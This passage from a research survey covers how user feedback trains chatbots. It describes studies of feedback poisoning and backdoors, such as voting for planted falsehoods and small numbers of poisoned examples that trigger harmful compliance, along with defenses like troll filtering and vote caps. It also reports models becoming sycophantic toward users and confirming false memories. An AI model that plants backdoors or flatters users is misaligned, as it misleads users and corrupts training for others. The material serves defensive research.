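These results came from simulated users whom the researchers had designed to reward harmful answers. Since then, evidence from real products has supported part of their concern. OpenAI partly blamed users' ratings for GPT-4o's sycophancy, though that bias was widespread rather than limited to a few vulnerable users. Conversations with Claude that risked distorting users' beliefs or judgment received above-average approval, and they became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine the cause of this increase, which may partly reflect who chose to give feedback.

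Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. On artificial prompts, it sometimes preferred the answer with more potential to undermine the user's judgment. An automated check meant to correct user feedback may therefore share the users' bias. None of this shows that a deployed model has learned to single out vulnerable people. Showing that would require comparing how a model treats them before and after training on user ratings.

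### The cost of ignoring unclear signals

A provider can protect a model from misleading feedback by learning only from clear signals, but this discards good lessons too. Kongsilp's third judge recognized 59 percent of plain acceptances as approval, down from 70 percent for the second. Many satisfied users also moved on without giving a verdict. As a result, the four models that avoided an early collapse learned from only 10 to 13 percent of their successful attempts, or about two a day. Models that learned from the true outcome had 20 or 21 lessons a day.

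Only 2 to 10 percent of the lessons failed over 60 days, but the gains did not last. The four models' scores fell from between 53 and 60 on day 14 to between 9 and 22 on day 60, no better than those of models that judged themselves. Models that learned from the true outcome stayed at about 62.

Kongsilp does not know why this happened. Having few lessons may not fully explain it, because some models in an earlier experiment had even fewer and kept their gains for two weeks. Repetition is another possible cause. Each night's training replayed roughly the last 40 to 50 lessons, so a lesson stayed in the replay for two or three nights when there were 20 new lessons a day, but for about three weeks when there were two. Each lesson therefore had far more total influence on the models with fewer lessons. Kongsilp proposes limiting a model that learns from the true outcome to two lessons a day.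 Varying the amount of nightly training as well would show whether repetition was the cause.

Clear signals may also come disproportionately from certain tasks or users. In the customer-service experiment, about three quarters of the lessons from true successes came from airline tasks, which were easier for the small models. The larger model improved from 28 to 35 percent on airline tasks but fell from 32 to 10 percent on telephone support, which it never practiced. A chatbot that learned only from enthusiastic praise could likewise neglect users who get a good answer and leave without comment.

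Unlike a model on one person's phone, a provider with a million users can ignore nine in ten feedback signals and still have plenty, provided that it checks which users and tasks it has left out. Where users cannot judge the result, the provider needs other evidence, such as the database record of whether a flight was canceled. Kongsilp also suggests learning from what users do later, since a returned product can reveal a failure that the buyer did not mention out of politeness. That evidence arrives late, and for many questions, including whether antibiotics cure colds, the provider's data contains no such record.

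## Experiments with hostile users and with defenses against them

Polite or mistaken users mislead a model by accident, and their errors often push it in different directions. A hostile user can repeat one lie as often as the provider allows. Feedback poisoning means giving dishonest feedback to change what a model does for other people.

The danger depends on whether an attacker needs a certain percentage of the ratings or only a certain number. Suppose a product collects ten million ratings between updates. If an attack required 1 percent of them, the attacker would need 100,000 false ratings, which would be hard to produce unnoticed. If 250 were enough regardless of the total, one person could supply them in a few days, and a large product would be no safer than a small one.

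### An attack with only prompts and votes

Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that ordinary users can do more than reinforce what a chatbot already says, even though they can only rate its answers and can't write its training data. A user can word a prompt so that the model sometimes produces a particular falsehood, then vote for the falsehood when it appears. If the provider trains on those votes, the model may come to favor the falsehood in conversations with other people too.

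The researchers simulated this on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it with KTO in one pass over 2,000 examples. The hostile user supplied 10 percent of these, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers that stood in for feedback from honest users. The falsehoods described invented animals called Wag and Drizzle. Each test question offered a false answer and a harmless one, and the researchers checked which one the model gave a higher probability.

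Before training, the model favored the false answer on 5 percent of questions. Afterward it did so on 51 percent, or 65 percent if the hostile prompts had also included a question like the test questions. An attacker who could write the training examples directly reached 97 percent, so limiting the attacker to votes reduced the effect by between a third and half. The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed near 60 percent, so a provider that checked only such tests would have missed the attack.

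Hilel and colleagues then used four invented news headlines, about Apple, the S&P 500, the Federal Reserve and American unemployment. They varied the amounts of hostile and ordinary feedback and trained the model 240 times for each combination. The table shows how often the model favored the false headline.

| Ordinary examples | No hostile examples | 1,000 hostile examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 27% | 85% |
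| 10,000 | 32% | 73% |

Even without hostile feedback, this small model often favored the false headline. The hostile examples raised that rate by 58 percentage points when mixed with 2,000 ordinary examples and by 41 points when mixed with 10,000. Five times as much ordinary feedback cut the hostile share of the data from 33 to 9 percent but reduced the effect by only about 30 percent.

The two versions of the paper describe the 73 percent differently. The first gives 1,000 hostile examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, while the revised version gives a ratio of 1:100, which would mean only 100 hostile examples. The first version is probably correct, because it states both quantities and compares the result with a run that had no hostile examples. If so, the 73 percent comes from a dataset that was 9 percent hostile, a far larger share than one user of a popular chatbot could supply.

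Hilel and colleagues explain that unrelated clean data does not cancel a consistent signal. For example, a thousand honest ratings of recipes do not make the model less likely to repeat a claim about interest rates. This outcome was especially likely in their experiment because the clean data came from UltraFeedback, which Zephyr's developers had already used to train the model. The researchers therefore expected those examples to change it very little. In a real product, some honest users would also have asked about the Federal Reserve and rated the true answers well.

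Their training method also favored the attack. They made one pass over the data in batches of 33, so each hostile example had a thirty-third of the weight in one update, and adding ordinary examples made the training longer without reducing that weight. A provider that fixed the number of updates and drew its examples at random would dilute the attack, because it would use fewer of the hostile examples.

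### What reached ordinary answers

A model can give a false answer a higher probability than the true one in a multiple-choice test and still almost never give that answer to a user. Suppose training raises the probability of a false sentence from one in a million to three in a million, while a true sentence stays at two in a million. The attack would count as a success on the test, though the model would almost never write either sentence.

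For the revised version, the researchers also asked open questions such as "What is Wag?" and had GPT-4o judge the replies. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 training examples were hostile, only 16 percent of the replies counted as poisoned. The scoring was fairly strict, since a reply that only hinted at the falsehood did not count. The training was also gentler than in the multiple-choice experiments. To keep the model from collapsing, the researchers cut the learning rate to a fifth and made three passes over the data, which gave each example about 60 percent of its earlier weight. Still, half is a very large share of the data, and the model seldom stated the planted facts in its own words.

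Insecure code carried over much better. In the first version, 40 percent of 5,000 examples rewarded code that skipped a standard security check. The model then favored such code in 53 percent of the tests, up from at most 3 percent. The figure was 60 percent in the revised version's open-ended tests. This may be because a hostile user's request for code looks much like any other programmer's, so what the model learns from one applies directly to the other.

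In the revised *LLM Hypnosis*, the effects under DPO were small, at 11 and 5 percent. These results support a more modest claim than the one in the abstract, which states that the effects persist under both KTO and DPO and that the weakness is therefore not specific to one method. All the models had about 7 billion parameters, and the tests covered only a few topics. Hilel and colleagues note that commercial providers may already filter out this kind of feedback.

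These experiments suggest that hostile users could make a chatbot somewhat more willing to accept the claim that people should take antibiotics for colds, but that getting it to make the claim unprompted would be much harder, especially while other people were rating the correct answer.

### When a fixed number of bad examples is enough

Earlier studies of poisoned preference data usually described an attack by the share of the data that was poisoned. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added comparisons that favored flattering or hostile mentions of a chosen company or group. The added comparisons made up 1 to 5 percent of the data, and the resulting reward models preferred answers with such mentions in 80 to 95 percent of comparisons with other answers. *SAFER* (2025) cites attacks that worked with even smaller shares, either 0.5 percent added comparisons or 0.3 percent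 reversed ones.

How much harm a given share of poisoned data does also depends on the model. In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) poisoned 3 percent of a dataset so that models would mention a certain name whenever a particular phrase appeared. Across 22 models, the average increase in such mentions ranged from less than 1 to 82 percentage points. Larger models were not reliably less vulnerable. The larger Llama 2 model was much less vulnerable than the smaller one, but the Qwen 2.5 model with 14 billion parameters was about ten times as vulnerable as the one with half a billion. Fu and colleagues used DPO, so the small effects of DPO in the Hypnosis experiments do not show that the method is safe. However, their attacker could write the answers, whereas a chatbot's users can only vote on them.

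Experiments like these can't separate the effect of the share of bad examples from the effect of their number, because in a dataset of fixed size, raising one raises the other. The same is true of the bad-advice experiments by Wang and colleagues, where the wrong health advice that caused mild misalignment made up 25 percent of the data, or 1,500 examples.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied the two separately. Their main experiments concerned pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns language from a huge body of text. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. They also planted a backdoor, a bad behavior that appears only in response to a trigger. Here, a certain phrase made the model write gibberish.

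The backdoor worked with 250 poisoned documents in models of every size tested, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

User feedback normally enters at a later stage, so the researchers' fine-tuning experiments are more relevant. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and the amount of clean data again made little difference. They estimated from a fitted curve that a 50 percent success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. They also trained GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80 percent, whether the dataset held 1,000,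 10,000 or 100,000.

A smaller learning rate made the attack harder, but less than proportionally. With 1,000 examples, cutting GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90, a factor of only 4.5. A provider that relied on a small learning rate alone would also slow the model's learning from honest users.

No fixed number of poisoned examples is enough under all conditions. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) taught models a habit of answering "Michael" in German. At a batch size of 128, the models needed about 500 poisoned examples to learn it. With 100,000 clean examples, one model picked up the habit from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. Adding clean data to 500 poisoned examples weakened the effect once the average batch held fewer than one poisoned example. With 1,500 poisoned examples, however, the habit appeared in 42 to 62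 percent of answers at its peak, even among 400,000 clean examples. Diluting bad data can even strengthen its effect, since another model trained on 15,000 poisoned examples and nothing else did not pick up the habit at all.

Souly and colleagues' attackers wrote the training text themselves, while a user can only reward what the model produces, so these results do not mean that 250 thumbs-up can corrupt a chatbot. The backdoors would also affect only people who typed the trigger. The researchers note that more complex behaviors might need more data, and they did not show that a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later training that commercial models receive.

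### Feedback on the same question

Theory at first seems to contradict these findings. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) calculates how many comparisons an attacker must add to produce a chosen model in a simplified version of DPO. If there are no other data, the number grows roughly with the square of the distance between the parameters of the reference model and those the attacker wants. If there are other data, the number must grow in proportion to the dataset, according to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), so the attack's success would depend on the attacker's share of the data.

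Whether the honest data cover the behavior under attack largely explains the disagreement. In a simplified model with few parameters, nearly every honest comparison can push against the attack. But a large language model can learn a response to a strange phrase without changing much else, and no honest example contains that phrase, so the honest data do little to counteract it.

Suppose 250 hostile votes favor an answer that recommends antibiotics for colds, while 9,750 other votes favor an accurate answer over it. The hostile votes are 2.5 percent of the total, and a model trained on all 10,000 will strongly prefer the accurate answer. If the lie is about a disease so rare that nobody else has rated an answer about it, the 250 votes are unanimous. Ten million votes on other subjects make little difference in either case. The attacker's share of all feedback therefore matters less than their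 share of the feedback on the targeted behavior. When nobody else has rated that behavior, only the number of hostile votes seems to matter.

Experiments on repairing poisoned models fit this explanation. Souly and colleagues took a GPT-3.5-turbo model with the German backdoor and trained it on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples brought the attack's success rate below 30 percent. In a separate experiment on Llama, unrelated clean data also removed a backdoor, but it took 100,000 examples to bring the success rate close to zero. The comparison is rough because the models, the backdoors and the success rates reached were different. A direct test would vary the number of honest ratings on the question under attack. Neither the Hypnosis experiments nor those on fixed numbers of poisoned examples did this.

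Unrelated clean data can also hide a problem without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that models trained on a mixture of harmful and benign examples may behave well in general but badly in contexts that resemble the harmful examples. In one test, harmful fish recipes made up 20 percent of the training data, and the researchers compared the model's answers in marine and ordinary settings. On some questions, misbehavior even fell as the harmful share rose. A provider that tests a model only on standard questions could mistakenly conclude that the clean data had removed the problem.

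### Judging users by their record

If a few bad signals can do harm, the provider has reason to find them before training. Meta worked on this in 2022, when it put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, on a public website for American adults. Users could give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a thumbs-down opened a list of reasons such as "off topic" or "rude." Microsoft's Tay had already shown the harm hostile users could do within a day. According to *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), Meta planned to train on the conversations in successive large batches rather than update the model live, which leaves time to filter the data.

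Paid reviewers rated 31 percent of the users' messages in one sample as poor quality, and 42 percent of those as rude or inappropriate. In a companion study, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) asked whether a provider should judge each message separately or consider everything its author had done.

The researchers built a test called SafetyMix, in which a small model learns to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. The model trained on 200 labeled messages, about ten from each user. The messages came from paid workers, but the hostile users were simulated. In the main test, half the users were these simulated trolls, who gave the wrong label 80 percent of the time, so about 40 percent of all labels were wrong.

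To find the wrong labels, the researchers split the data into parts and trained a model on all but one of them. They had it predict the labels in the part it had not seen and compared its predictions with the users' labels. They then tried several ways of acting on the disagreements:

- Message filtering removed each message whose label disagreed with the prediction.
- User filtering removed everything from a user whose labels disagreed too often.
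- Combined filtering removed the worst users completely, then individual suspicious messages from everyone else.
- Blended scoring rated each message partly on its own label and partly on the average score of the same user's other messages.

If the blended method gives equal weight to a message's own score and the average score of its author's other messages, a doubtful message that scores 0.6 would end up at 0.75 if the others average 0.9, and at 0.4 if they average 0.2. The provider removes messages that score below a chosen threshold.

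The table gives the error rate of the final model on clean test messages. In the last column, the trolls wrote only unsafe messages that were hard to recognize, such as insults without swear words, and labeled them all safe. Ju and colleagues call these users "gaslight trolls."

| Method | No trolls | Half ordinary trolls | Half gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 4% | 31% | 21% |
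| Message filtering | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| User filtering | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Combined filtering | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Blended scoring | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect knowledge of the bad labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, combined filtering reduced the error from 31 to 12 percent, close to the 8 percent possible with perfect knowledge. Without trolls, it raised the error only from 4 to 5 percent. Removing whole users was less effective than removing single messages, because the trolls labeled a fifth of their messages correctly and the model had little data to spare.

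Every filter that removed data made the results worse against gaslight trolls. Ju and colleagues suspect that the model could not recognize the hidden insults because it never saw any with the correct label. User filtering removed 63 percent of the trolls' examples and nothing from honest users, yet the error rose from 21 to 38 percent. Ju and colleagues do not explain this increase, but it shows that a filter can remove data only from hostile users and still leave a worse training set.

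The researchers also tried blended scoring on 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3's users, which reviewers had labeled by hand. It identified poor messages more accurately than scoring each message alone, which is evidence that people who send one bad message tend to send others. The test doesn't show how well the method would detect dishonest thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, because the reviewers judged what people wrote, not how they rated the chatbot.

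An attacker can also build up trust before attacking. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) tested this with AI agents that write to a shared memory. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.667, which rises with good contributions and falls with bad ones. An agent that behaved well for 100 operations reached 0.902, then fell to 0.249 after making 100 contradictory entries. No honest agent lost the system's trust.

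If every good operation had one fixed weight and every bad operation another, these figures imply that a bad operation counted almost four times as much as a good one. Even so, the agent could have made about 30 bad entries before its score fell below one half. That might be harmless in a memory that someone can correct, but in Souly and colleagues' experiments, 20 bad examples were sometimes enough to plant a backdoor. A provider that trains in batches can avoid this problem by scoring users at the end of the collection period and applying each score to everything that user sent.

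### What filtering costs honest users

Against ordinary trolls, only 54 percent of the examples that combined filtering removed were troll examples, and the rest were honest feedback. This loss hardly mattered in SafetyMix, because honest users agreed about which messages were safe, so one could replace another. Losing honest feedback matters much more when it comes from users who know something that others don't, like the pharmacists who noticed the wrong dose. A filter that judges whole users might also discard their ratings on other subjects.

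Filtering can also change the apparent majority view. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from preference data. This reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that many inconsistent answers are not real preferences, in which case the new verdicts may be better. But some people probably answer inconsistently because the cases are hard, so a provider would need other evidence to know whether the new verdicts are correct.

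Newer methods reduce the influence of suspicious feedback by degrees. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable each annotator is and makes smaller training updates from the feedback of unreliable ones, so a mildly unusual person keeps some influence. The method works best when the data identify who gave each rating, which one of the study's two datasets did not. It also infers the correct labels and the annotators' reliability together, so a minority that is right may look unreliable simply because it disagrees with the majority.

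*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* adds a correction to suspicious votes. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) instead removes or reduces the weight of the comparisons that most affect training. It is designed for an attacker who can reverse a limited number of votes. Each reversal does double damage because it removes an honest vote and adds a false one. Dissenting votes have the greatest effect on training in DPO, so this method may trim users' justified corrections. The paper's guarantees account for the bias that trimming introduces.

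A provider usually doesn't know how much of its feedback is hostile, so it also has to guess how much to remove. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for training data that combine images and text, estimates how much to remove. In one test, an attacker controlled 20 percent of the data. The filter removed 20.07 percent, including every poisoned example, and cut the attack's success rate from 99 to 4 percent. In another test, 25 percent of the data was poisoned. The filter again removed every poisoned example, but it discarded half the data, including a third of the clean examples. It can also miss small sets of poisoned examples. This would be a serious problem with user feedback, where a few hundred hostile ratings may be a tiny part of the total.

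### Defenses that do not identify hostile users

Some defenses do not require identifying hostile users. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that it helped to train the reward model and the language model on separate data. Detection did not work because their poisoned comparisons resembled ordinary ones too closely. When both models use the same data, the language model learns to write the poisoned answers and the reward model learns to favor them. Separating the data does little harm to honest users, though it leaves each model with less to learn from.

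A provider can also write its own examples on subjects where a lie would be profitable or dangerous. The repair of the German backdoor suggests that a hundred relevant examples may achieve more than many unrelated ones. But the provider has to know which lie to correct, and attackers are likely to choose subjects it has not thought about.

Limits on the influence of votes work even if nobody has noticed that the feedback is false. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a deployed system in which AI coding agents share notes about a company's software. Each note has a trust score from 0 to 10. Votes by agents contribute at most 4 points, and votes by people at most 2. Each identity gets one vote per note, and the system pulls the results toward a neutral value, as if every note had started with ten evenly split votes from agents and three from people.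 A recent, well-documented note starts at 7.0, and three favorable votes from agents and one from a person raise it only to 7.71.

The system limits each kind of vote separately, so someone with hundreds of fake human accounts could not raise such a note's score above 8. The limit also applies to honest users, so if fifty engineers found the note useful and no agent voted on it, their votes would raise its score only to 7.94.

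## Experiments on adapting to one user

Vote limits and troll filters exist to protect other people. When a change affects only the user who asked for it, a provider can drop most of these precautions and adapt much faster. The shrinkage formula gives even the first rating from a very consistent user most of the weight in an estimate of that user's own taste. But one person supplies only a handful of ratings, while a reward model normally needs thousands. A model that adapts quickly may also learn to say false things that please its user.

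### A few weights for each person

Reward factorization reduces how much the provider has to learn about each person. It splits the reward model into features, which all users share, and a short list of weights, w, for each user. If φ₁(x, y), φ₂(x, y) and so on are the scores of answer y to prompt x on features such as gentleness and brevity, the answer's reward for user i is

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁φ₁(x, y) + wᵢ₂φ₂(x, y) + …

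Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) call their version PReF in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) proposed the same design at about the same time in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*.

The provider first learns the features from many people. In PReF, several people compare the same pairs of answers, and their choices fill a table with one row per person and one column per pair. Software then looks for features and weights that together predict the table under the Bradley–Terry model. Nobody has to name the features in advance. When Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label the features PReF had found, its labels included "Informal vs. Formal."

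When a new user arrives, the software keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights. In one test with 40 ratings per user, adding features beyond about six brought little improvement, so the software had to estimate only about six weights for each user. The software can then use the resulting rewards to steer the model's answers as the model writes them, without changing the model's parameters.

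Suppose there are two features, each scored from 0 to 3, and three accurate answers to the question about antibiotics and colds.

| Answer | Gentleness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt sentence | 0 | 3 |
| Kind sentence | 2 | 2 |
| Kind paragraph | 3 | 0 |

Let g and b be a new user's weights on gentleness and brevity. The blunt sentence earns a reward of 3b from this user, the kind sentence 2g + 2b, and the kind paragraph 3g. If the user picks the paragraph over the blunt sentence, g is probably larger than b. If the user then picks the kind sentence over the paragraph, b is probably more than half of g. Weights of 1 and 0.7 fit both choices and give the three answers rewards of 2.1, 3.4 and 3. The software can now predict, with 79 percent confidence, that the user would choose the kind sentence over the blunt one. It can also score answers about sprained ankles, though this user has never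 rated any.

The user's first choice alone could not have shown whether they wanted kindness or length. PReF therefore chooses each new question to reduce uncertainty about the weights as much as possible. With 15 questions chosen this way, it did as well as with more than 40 random ones.

The example also has a serious flaw, because neither feature measures whether an answer is true. The false answer "Antibiotics might be worth a try" could score 3 on gentleness and 2 on brevity, for a reward of 4.4, and beat all three accurate answers.

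### How many ratings it takes

Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with a single reward model for everyone and with a separate reward model for each user. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF was 10 to 15 percent better than the shared model at distinguishing the response the user preferred from the one they rejected. The separate models did poorly because each had to learn from scratch what makes any response good. They needed about 25 times as much data to match PReF.

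Most of these users were language models playing people with assigned tastes. The researchers also recruited 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of answers. PReF learned from the first 15 comparisons. In the last 15, the volunteers chose between an ordinary GPT-4o answer and a personalized version. They preferred the personalized one 67 percent of the time (95 percent interval, 57 to 77 percent).

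Barreto and colleagues simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 properties, such as an answer's length or its number of adverbs. After ten ratings from each of 500 new users, their method predicted about 70 percent of those users' other choices. Personal weights brought no improvement when the software had learned its features without knowing who gave which rating. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which saw the same ten ratings in their prompts, did no better than chance. Both models are old, and few real users care how many adverbs an answer contains, so their results are weak evidence against personalizing current models through prompts.

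Barreto and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the error in learning the features. Adding ratings from new people lowers this limit more than adding ratings from the same people, so fast adaptation to one user depends on first collecting ratings from many others.

In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use written descriptions instead of numerical weights. Their reward model reads a user's past choices, writes a profile of the user and a scoring guide for the current question, and then scores the possible answers. They tested it on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, using one to four earlier choices per user.

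| Earlier choices per user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% |
| 2 | 64.6% |
| 3 | 72.7% |
| 4 | 72.5% |

An ordinary reward model with no information about individual users scored 67.2 percent on the same benchmark, so personalizing from only one or two choices was worse than not personalizing. Zhang and colleagues explain that a single choice may be a one-off and that two are too few to establish a pattern. Three choices may not be the right minimum in other settings. This test covered 131 users. PReF already beat the shared model with five answers and kept improving up to twenty.

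When P-GenRM combined 16 scores based on the user's own choices with scores from eight similar users, its accuracy rose to 75.9 percent. With 16 similar users, accuracy fell to 72.6 percent, perhaps because the additional users had less in common with the user.

The gains nearly disappear in some data from real people. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from many countries rated chatbots' answers. Their own method, Meta Reward Modeling, correctly predicted 65.2 percent of the choices of people who had not taken part in its training, compared with 64.2 percent for a reward model without personalization and 63.1 percent for LoRe, which has the same basic design as PReF. Shenfeld and colleagues had reported large gains on PRISM, but they had added simulated ratings because too few real participants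 had rated the same answers. On a second dataset, with 50 ratings from each new user, Meta Reward Modeling's advantage was a little larger, at 69.6 percent against 67.8.

Meta Reward Modeling differs from PReF in where a new user's weights start. PReF pulls them toward zero, which means no preference at all. Cai and colleagues learn a shared starting point from which one small adjustment is usually enough. If p is the probability that the starting weights gave to the user's actual choice, that choice changes the weights by

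α × (1 − p) × (features of the chosen answer − features of the rejected answer),

where α is the step size. A surprising choice therefore moves the weights further than an expected one. In the example with three answers, suppose the starting weights are 1 and 1, α is 0.1, and a new user picks the kind paragraph over the blunt sentence. The weights become 1.15 and 0.85, and the kind sentence still has the highest reward. PReF would have put the paragraph first after that one choice. Starting from typical users makes the method slower to believe a single click, which is what shrinkage recommends when tastes are fairly similar.

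A provider can't assume that a personalization method that works on average also works for people with unusual tastes. Meta Reward Modeling's accuracy was about 38 percent for the tenth of new users in PRISM that it predicted worst, while guessing would be expected to reach 50 percent. Some of these errors are due to chance, because most participants had only about six conversations and half of those were used for testing.

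### What the accuracy figures leave out

These accuracy figures measure how well software predicts which of two answers a person will choose. If a user always prefers answers that praise their plans, a reward model that learns this will score well. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may not fully capture user satisfaction, and they did not use their reward model to produce answers.

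Zhang and colleagues did train a chatbot with theirs. Its average rating for personalized quality rose from 2.95 to 3.35 on a five-point scale, but the raters were three AI models. PReF's human volunteers preferred the personalized answers, but they judged each one right after reading it. To find out whether personalization leaves people better off, researchers would have to follow users for weeks or months and check, for example, whether the advice they received had helped.

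Votes are a poor guide here because some people like to hear that they are right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how often people prefer the more agreeable of two answers. In two well-known collections of human votes, people preferred the more agreeable answer about 9 to 11 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In a third, the gap was only 1.5 points. Most often the two answers were equally agreeable, and agreement was often appropriate because the user was right. These results weaken the idea that human feedback in general teaches models to flatter.

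A few users can have a strong preference even when the average preference is weak. If a tenth of users choose the more agreeable answer 90 percent of the time and everyone else chooses it 51 percent of the time, the overall rate is about 55 percent. A shared reward model would then learn only a slight advantage for agreement, about 0.2 on the Bradley–Terry scale. Personal weights would raise that advantage to 2.2 for the tenth who most want agreement, so an accurate reward model would make the assistant most sycophantic toward them.

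### Memory, profiles and sycophancy

Most assistants personalize more simply, with saved memories or earlier conversations. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks as they normally would. The researchers then asked five models about ten personal conflicts, taken from a Reddit forum, in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not hint that the user had done something wrong. The table shows how often answers were sycophantic without any context, and the change in percentage points when the model saw a student's conversations or a short profile based on them.

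| Model | No context | With conversations | With profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. Some of the effect also had nothing to do with the user, since filling the prompt with unrelated artificial conversations raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

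Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller effect in a larger test. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages that invited agreement, each written for a particular invented person, and counted only cases where the model agreed when it should have objected. Placing that person's profile directly before the message raised the rate of this inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference, and a long technical conversation slightly reduced the rate, unlike the unrelated conversations in the student study. When such a conversation separated the profile from the message, the increase was only 2.4 points.

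The two studies used different models and definitions, so the gap between 7 and 45 points is expected. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 did not become much more sycophantic on these tests when a user's profile was in the prompt. Neither study measured how often adapting to a user makes a model more sycophantic in everyday use, because the researchers supplied the students' advice questions and the 14 models responded to invented people.

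Profiles can distort answers in other ways. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with and without profiles and retrieved memories. With them, scores were worse on average by 46 percent for bringing in irrelevant personal details, 42 percent for leaving out useful options and 62 percent for sycophancy. These percentages depend on the study's scoring scales, so they can't be compared with the percentage-point changes above. The sycophancy score also measured how far an answer shifted toward the user's preferences compared with a general answer, and some of that shift may have been helpful.

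A user's history can also cause factual errors. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) describes models that answer a factual question correctly without the user's history but incorrectly with it, sometimes reinforcing the user's misconception. The paper proposes a method that detects such errors while the model is answering and weakens the influence of the history. It reports that the method improves factual accuracy without reducing performance on questions where personalization is useful.

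### False notes and passing wishes

A saved memory can be false. The software may have misunderstood a joke, or the user may have been asking on behalf of a friend. Somebody else may have planted the memory, for instance by hiding an instruction in a document that the user asked the assistant to summarize. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests a related weakness by asking models about plausible events that are not in their stored memories. A model fails if it confirms them. If an assistant wrongly agrees that a user once mentioned a penicillin allergy, and then saves the claim, it will treat the mistake as fact in later conversations.

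Other notes are true when the software saves them but don't stay true. For example, someone in a hurry asks for a one-line answer, and the assistant saves "prefers short answers." That note can give a single remark full weight in every later conversation, whereas a user's first score in the earlier gentleness example had a weight of one fifth. Reward factorization has a similar problem if the weights never change, and Cai and colleagues list fixed preferences as a limiting assumption of their method. Zhang and colleagues note that the same person may want brevity while driving and more expressive answers in casual conversation, so their model writes a new scoring guide for each question.

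A provider can reduce both problems by recording the source and date of each note and applying it only in the kind of conversation that produced it. The assistant could follow a request for "short answers today" immediately, and ask about making it permanent only if the user repeats it on other days. The assistant should check a note about an allergy with the user before relying on it, because an error there could cause serious harm, while a false note about a preference usually just annoys the user briefly.

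### What a user may change

A common position is that users may set the tone and format of answers but may not change facts or safety rules. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules broadly follow this division. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its December 2025 version, lets users override many of its style defaults but also has rules that neither users nor developers can override. It also says that the factual content of an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, allows users to ask for crude language or harsh feedback but sets a few limits that no instruction can remove.

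In reward factorization, a provider could enforce this division by giving accuracy the same weight for everyone. With a bonus of 10 for accuracy, the kind sentence from the earlier example would have a reward of 13.4, and the false answer about antibiotics would stay at 4.4. But a user who chooses very consistently can end up with much larger weights. If the weights on gentleness and brevity were both 20 times as large, the false answer would win again, 88 to 78. A safer method is to discard false or dangerous answers first, then use personal weights to choose among the rest. Cai and colleagues suggest such a filter for safety.

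The division is less clear for choices about what to include. In the student study, two of the models explained political topics. When a model could infer a student's views, its explanations moved 0.25 to 0.5 points closer to those views on a four-point scale. Every sentence in such an explanation could be true. A list of careers can also leave out the ones a profile makes seem unlikely without stating anything false.

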